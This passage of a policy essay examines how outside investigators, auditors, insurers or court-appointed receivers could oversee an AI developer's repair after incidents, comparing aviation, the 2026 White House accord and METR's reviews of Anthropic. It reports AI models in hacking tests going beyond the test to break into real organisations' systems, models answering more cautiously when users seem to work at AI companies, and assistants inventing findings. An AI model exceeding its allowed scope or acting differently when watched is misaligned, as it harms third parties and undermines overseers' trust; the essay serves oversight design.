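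Finding the right cause doesn't guarantee the right repair either. After a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009, Congress had the FAA raise the flying experience required of co-pilots to 1,500 hours. Ortega cites the rule as an example of a regulator learning from an accident. But both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, and the NTSB blamed the captain's reaction to a warning that the plane was about to stall. If one body investigates and another makes the rules, somebody needs to check that the new rule addresses the cause.

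Under the air-accident model, someone else would have led the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI would have been a party to it. OpenAI's engineers would have explained the training records and run the tests, and the investigators would have chosen the dates, including those in May. The company's lawyers and communications staff would have had much less influence over the text of the report.

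The comparison is weaker on evidence and speed. Crash investigators can collect the wreckage themselves, but nearly all the evidence about an AI incident is on the developer's computers, which is why Ezell and colleagues and GovAI both emphasize record-keeping so strongly. NTSB investigations also often take more than a year, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. Aviation copes with slow investigations because the FAA can ground a type of aircraft on early evidence. An AI investigator without a regulator working alongside it would probably publish its findings long after the developer had restarted the system.

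### Standing auditors and who should hire them

Other proposals would have outsiders check developers continuously, so that nobody has to find and brief an outside team after a failure. Apollo Research argues that tests on the finished version of a model come too late to catch failures like the Hugging Face breach, which begin much earlier in development. It proposes embedding evaluators who have the same access as employees. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, so it has a stake in the idea, but its argument about timing seems right.

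Under the best-known scheme, governments would license private organisations to certify developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. A developer that opted in would have to meet a private body's safety standards, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several licensed bodies would compete. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He also wants to govern the whole company instead of individual models, because models change almost every week. This would let the certifier examine training runs and internal tests.

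After an incident, the certifier's obvious threat would be to withdraw its certificate, and with it the developer's legal protection. But Ball's proposal would protect developers only against claims over misuse by customers. The threat might therefore carry less weight when a developer's own agents do the damage, because the developer could already be sued for that.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Ball has compared his scheme to bank supervision. The comparison is incomplete, because American regulators can close a failing bank and hand it to a receiver, while a private certifier could only refuse approval.

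The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law for a multi-year pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill, SB 813, would have offered stronger protection, but it failed.

In most of these schemes, the developer would choose its verifier and pay it. AI Frontiers objects that verifiers would then have a financial reason to be lenient. Competition could make this worse, because a strict verifier might lose clients to a lenient one. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it might not notice the leniency, since the main argument for private verifiers is that they understand AI systems better than the government does.

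Good experimental evidence for this objection comes from another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly chose a group of factories, assigned each one an auditor at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

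The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the choice of auditor. Pollution can also be measured against a legal limit, while the quality of an AI developer's repair is partly a matter of judgment. Still, AI lawmakers could easily copy most of the design by charging developers a levy and having an official assign the verifiers. Random assignment would be harder because few firms are qualified, and some of them would already have advised the developer.

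AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that certified a bad repair would have to pay for the next accident. Insurers could charge a developer more until it fixed the problem, or refuse to cover it. If the law forbade developers to operate without insurance, a developer that every insurer refused would have to stop operating.

The insurer's incentive is limited by how much its policy would pay, though. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, the policy pays at most $1 billion, and a repair would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. The repair is worth $1 billion a year to the public but only $10 million a year to the insurer, which would have little reason to insist on a repair that cost more than that. Insurers would also struggle to set prices, because there have been so few serious failures. The Hugging Face breach might have led to a fairly small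 claim, although it revealed a good deal about what the next breach could cost.

### The White House accord

The companies have agreed to less demanding measures. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

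The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

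The order of these dates is a little odd. The auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards, which the company will write itself. An auditor could then work carefully and still establish only that a developer had met low standards it had set itself. PwC's assessments of Facebook had much the same weakness.

Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these rules, so a firm could help design a developer's controls and then certify them. Desai adds that independence matters most when an auditor finds something serious and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the question. Under the accord, such findings go to the developer's own safety team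 and board committee, and the company decides what to do.

The auditors could still be useful after an incident. A firm that had spent six months inside a developer would already know the systems and the people, and could start checking a repair immediately. For that to help anyone outside the company, the contract signed in December would have to let the auditor investigate incidents, test repairs and tell an official if the developer restarted too early. The companies are free to include such terms, but the White House hasn't asked them to.

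Most of these proposals are more definite about investigation than about stopping work.

| Proposal | Who investigates | Who repairs | Who verifies the repair | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien, Ee and Williams | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Ortega | A government agency | Developers, as the agency directs | Presumably the agency | The agency coordinates containment; its power to shut down a model is unclear |
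| METR | Independent researchers, as leaders or reviewers | The developer | The same researchers, who assess the planned repair | The developer |
| GovAI | Independent investigators, in serious cases | The developer, under a written plan | Presumably a regulator, by following up the plan | No new power among the seven recommendations |
| Air-accident model | An independent board, with the manufacturer as a party | The manufacturer | The regulator | The regulator |
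| Licensed verifiers | The verifier, through its audits | The developer | The verifier | The verifier can withhold approval; the FRONTIER Act adds a federal emergency authority |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer | The insurer | Insurers, in effect, by refusing cover |
| White House accord | The developer's safety team | The developer | An auditor the developer hires, and a board committee | The developer |

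## Could an outsider run an AI developer's remediation?

An outsider could probably take charge of an AI developer's training, internal testing or safety work after a failure, but would need the developer's own engineers to do most of the repair. Nobody has tried it yet. The closest evidence comes from outsiders whom developers have invited in, and from 2023, when OpenAI's employees helped overturn a decision by their board.

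### Finding enough people

Nobody seems to have counted the qualified people outside the developers, but one small nonprofit, METR, does a surprising share of the work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four of the leading developers. Besides its inquiry at OpenAI, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, and their main aim was to estimate how fast the company was improving its models and how much of that improvement was due to AI.

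Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). By that standard, probably no outside group could audit a frontier developer today, let alone run its remediation.

A receiver wouldn't need to meet that standard, though. California's prison receiver didn't treat patients himself. A receiver at an AI developer would likewise keep the developer's engineers and bring in enough experts to notice when those engineers were wrong. A few experts may be enough. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

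Outside experts also make mistakes, and one who took over a developer's testing could easily repeat the kind of mistake that had led to the takeover. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and deliberately left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In another set of tests, which an outside partner had built for Anthropic, a configuration error let Claude models break into real companies' systems.

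Many of the experts also have ties to the developers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would often have to decline the audit.

Anthropic's rule is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This would exclude many people who know how frontier models work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors who come from AI companies may own shares they can't sell for some time. A court could let such people advise on technical questions while somebody else made the decisions.

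More funding could increase the supply of outside evaluators. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, and it isn't obvious that its evaluators will be more independent than METR's.

### Too much to read

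In July 2026 Anthropic used an AI tool to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during hacking tests, and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting files for METR, the company discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

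Any outsider would have to rely on AI in the same way. Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken one person more than 750 years of full-time work.

The outside researchers at OpenAI found that AI assistants can be unreliable. Theirs wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they couldn't have done the work in six days without AI.

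The researchers also needed OpenAI's help to use the assistants effectively. The model's safety filters hindered their analysis of an account of hacking until OpenAI provided a version without them. OpenAI also let them process text ten times faster by the third visit than on the first. A developer that resented an investigation could slow it considerably by keeping its normal limits in place.

An outsider could avoid this by using another company's model, which would also be less likely to cover up for the model under investigation. But the developer's records would then pass through a competitor's software. A model with downloadable weights could run on an isolated machine instead, though it might be weaker than the model whose work it was checking.

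Whichever model the outsider used, they could roughly estimate how many incidents it missed by planting fake ones among the real transcripts. If the model found 45 of 50 fakes, it would probably miss about a tenth of similar real incidents. The outsider would still learn little about kinds of incident that nobody had thought to fake.

A model may also behave differently for outsiders who test it directly than it does for its developer. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Newer models don't mention the user's identity in their reasoning, as older ones sometimes did, so the effect is harder to detect.

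Chiodo proposes observing models without revealing that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. An outsider would probably need both observation and tests, and could run the tests through ordinary employee and customer accounts.

### What an outsider would have to see

An investigator rarely needs a copy of a model's weights, because running the model on the developer's own machines is usually enough. Training records and transcripts are harder to protect, because the investigator has to read them. They can help a competitor build a better model or help a criminal get around the developer's safeguards.

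Working on site reduces the danger of leaks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR employees using Anthropic's equipment in its offices, so they don't need to take files home. They can still remember what they read, though, and METR has worked with four competing developers. Government security clearances would help with the most dangerous material, but they can take months, so an authority would have to clear people before an incident.

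METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much the private material can matter. For the review published on October 20, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report. This was enough to judge Anthropic's reasoning. They agreed that misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, probably posed little risk of a catastrophe, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They thought the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

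The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But even a candid report didn't let them check its facts against the company's own systems.

METR had much more evidence for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of the same risk report, about AI speeding up research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

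Anthropic's public report said that AI was making the company's research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic's best estimate was a speedup of just under two times, but the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public version gave readers a firmer impression than the company's analysis supported, though it wasn't false. A developer's public account of its own remediation could mislead people in the same way.

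METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a useful table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but anyone who already distrusted METR would still have little reason to accept its conclusions.

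### Whether the staff would obey

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was chief executive again and most of the board was leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, which Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but the staff had much of what they call real authority.

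A receiver might face the same threat. California law generally lets employees leave for a competitor whenever they like, and the people who understand a frontier model would have no trouble finding work. Bankrupt companies often pay important employees to stay, but that may not be enough for engineers who believe a receiver will make them lose to competitors.

A court-appointed receiver would probably provoke less resistance from staff than OpenAI's board did when it fired Sam Altman in 2023. The board barely explained its decision, and many employees had money at stake in a planned share sale. A judge would hear evidence and publish reasons before appointing a receiver. Some engineers might also welcome the appointment, particularly those whose warnings managers had ignored.

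A court could give a receiver control of training, safety staff and the internal use of models, and leave sales and existing products with the developer's managers. Hundreds of millions of people use the largest developers' products, and shutting those products down would harm many who had nothing to do with the failure. The worst incidents of 2026 mostly involved models in training or testing, and OpenAI paused that work in September without having to close ChatGPT.

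The separation wouldn't be perfect. The same security team may protect both the research computers and the customers' data, and engineers may use an unreleased model to maintain a released product. If a receiver stopped internal use of that model, customers might notice. The managers would also have an incentive to reclassify research as product work. The court would need to give the receiver authority over the model wherever it ran, even if the managers kept control of everything else there.

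### Rivals and reporting

A halt sets a developer back further when it is progressing quickly. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, so in a six-week halt it would now lose roughly as much progress as it once made in twelve weeks. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. If so, banning all internal use of AI would slow the company from 2 times its old pace to about 1.2 times. These figures are very uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. But they suggest that a receiver should stop no more work than the danger requires.

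Competitors would gain most from a halt that applied to only one company. Rules for every developer would avoid this, but a court dealing with one company's failure usually couldn't impose them.

Fear of a takeover could also make developers report less. Suppose a takeover would cost a developer $1 billion, and an incident it hides has a 25% chance of becoming public. If every serious incident leads to a takeover, reporting costs $1 billion and hiding costs $250 million on average, so the developer hides the incident. Now suppose an honest report leads only to a $100 million investigation, while a hidden incident still leads to a takeover if it becomes public. Reporting is then cheaper than hiding, which still costs $250 million on average.

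There is very little evidence about how AI developers would respond, apart from METR's worry about future invitations. But Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was collecting files for METR, and then disclosed it. A planned visit from outsiders can make a company search more carefully, at least when the company has invited them and doesn't expect them to take over.

### Terms for a workable mandate

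A court or regulator should appoint the outsider, because an expert the developer can dismiss will find it hard to give unwelcome orders. SE Gyges makes this complaint about METR, whose authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic permits. The developer should still pay for the outsider's work, but through a third party. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

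Their plan covers routine assessments, and a receivership could cost much more. But the fund could keep a group of vetted experts ready, and the responsible developer could repay it after an incident. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors so that none worked with the same company for too long. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors among employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotation would reduce that risk, though each replacement would have to learn the systems. Replacing a few people at a time would lose less knowledge.

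The order should name the functions the outsider controls, such as training, internal deployment and security testing, and leave everything else to the managers. This would keep products running and might reassure the staff. The order shouldn't limit the inquiry to particular dates the way OpenAI did with METR, because an outsider who finds signs of an earlier failure needs to be free to investigate.

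The outsider needs access to the developer's engineers as well as its documents. Chiodo exaggerated in telling Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, but only the engineers can explain which documents matter. The outsider also needs to search the original logs, run the models and use enough computing power without asking the managers each time. In return, the outsider would work on the developer's machines, and the developer could record every file the outsider opened.

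Employees should be able to speak to the outsider in private, without asking a manager. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The mandate should make that a right and define in advance what staff may disclose, so that the company can't decide afterwards that somebody said too much. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected way for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Employees need the same protection, and a judge or regulator should review any dismissal connected with the inquiry.

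An outsider's power to halt work should start narrow and temporary. The outsider might be able to stop a particular training run for three days on reasonable suspicion, but have to convince a judge to extend the order. That limits how much rivals gain if the suspicion proves wrong. The developer's staff should keep their power to stop a dangerous run, since they may be the first to notice it. But only the outsider should be able to restart a run that the outsider has stopped.

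Anthropic's latest terms with METR are a good start on publication. Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's reports, but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The terms for the November assessment were looser and let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. Some redactions may be needed, because a full report could show other people how to repeat the attack, so Chiodo goes too far in thinking that a company that reserves any right to redact has already lost the argument on safety. But somebody other than the developer should settle disputes over redactions, and the judge or regulator should get an unredacted copy.

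The outsider should state at the start what would count as a successful repair. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Tests of how capable a model is won't be enough. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. The outsider can more easily measure whether the safeguards work, by staging escapes without warning and timing the response.

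Twenty successful drills in a row would give only limited reassurance, because a system that failed 13% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing them all. With 300 successes in a row, an inspector could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1%, at least for escapes like the staged ones. Running that many drills is practical on a computer, and the inspector should keep inventing new ones so that the developer can't just prepare for the old ones.

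The order should have an end date, and the outsider should have to persuade a judge to extend it. The developer could regain control in stages, as has happened in California's prisons, starting with low-risk tests and ending with training of the most capable models. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model that failed, so the drills should use its newest one. Inspectors should also return unannounced for a few years to repeat the drills, since companies under monitors tended to slip back once the monitors left.
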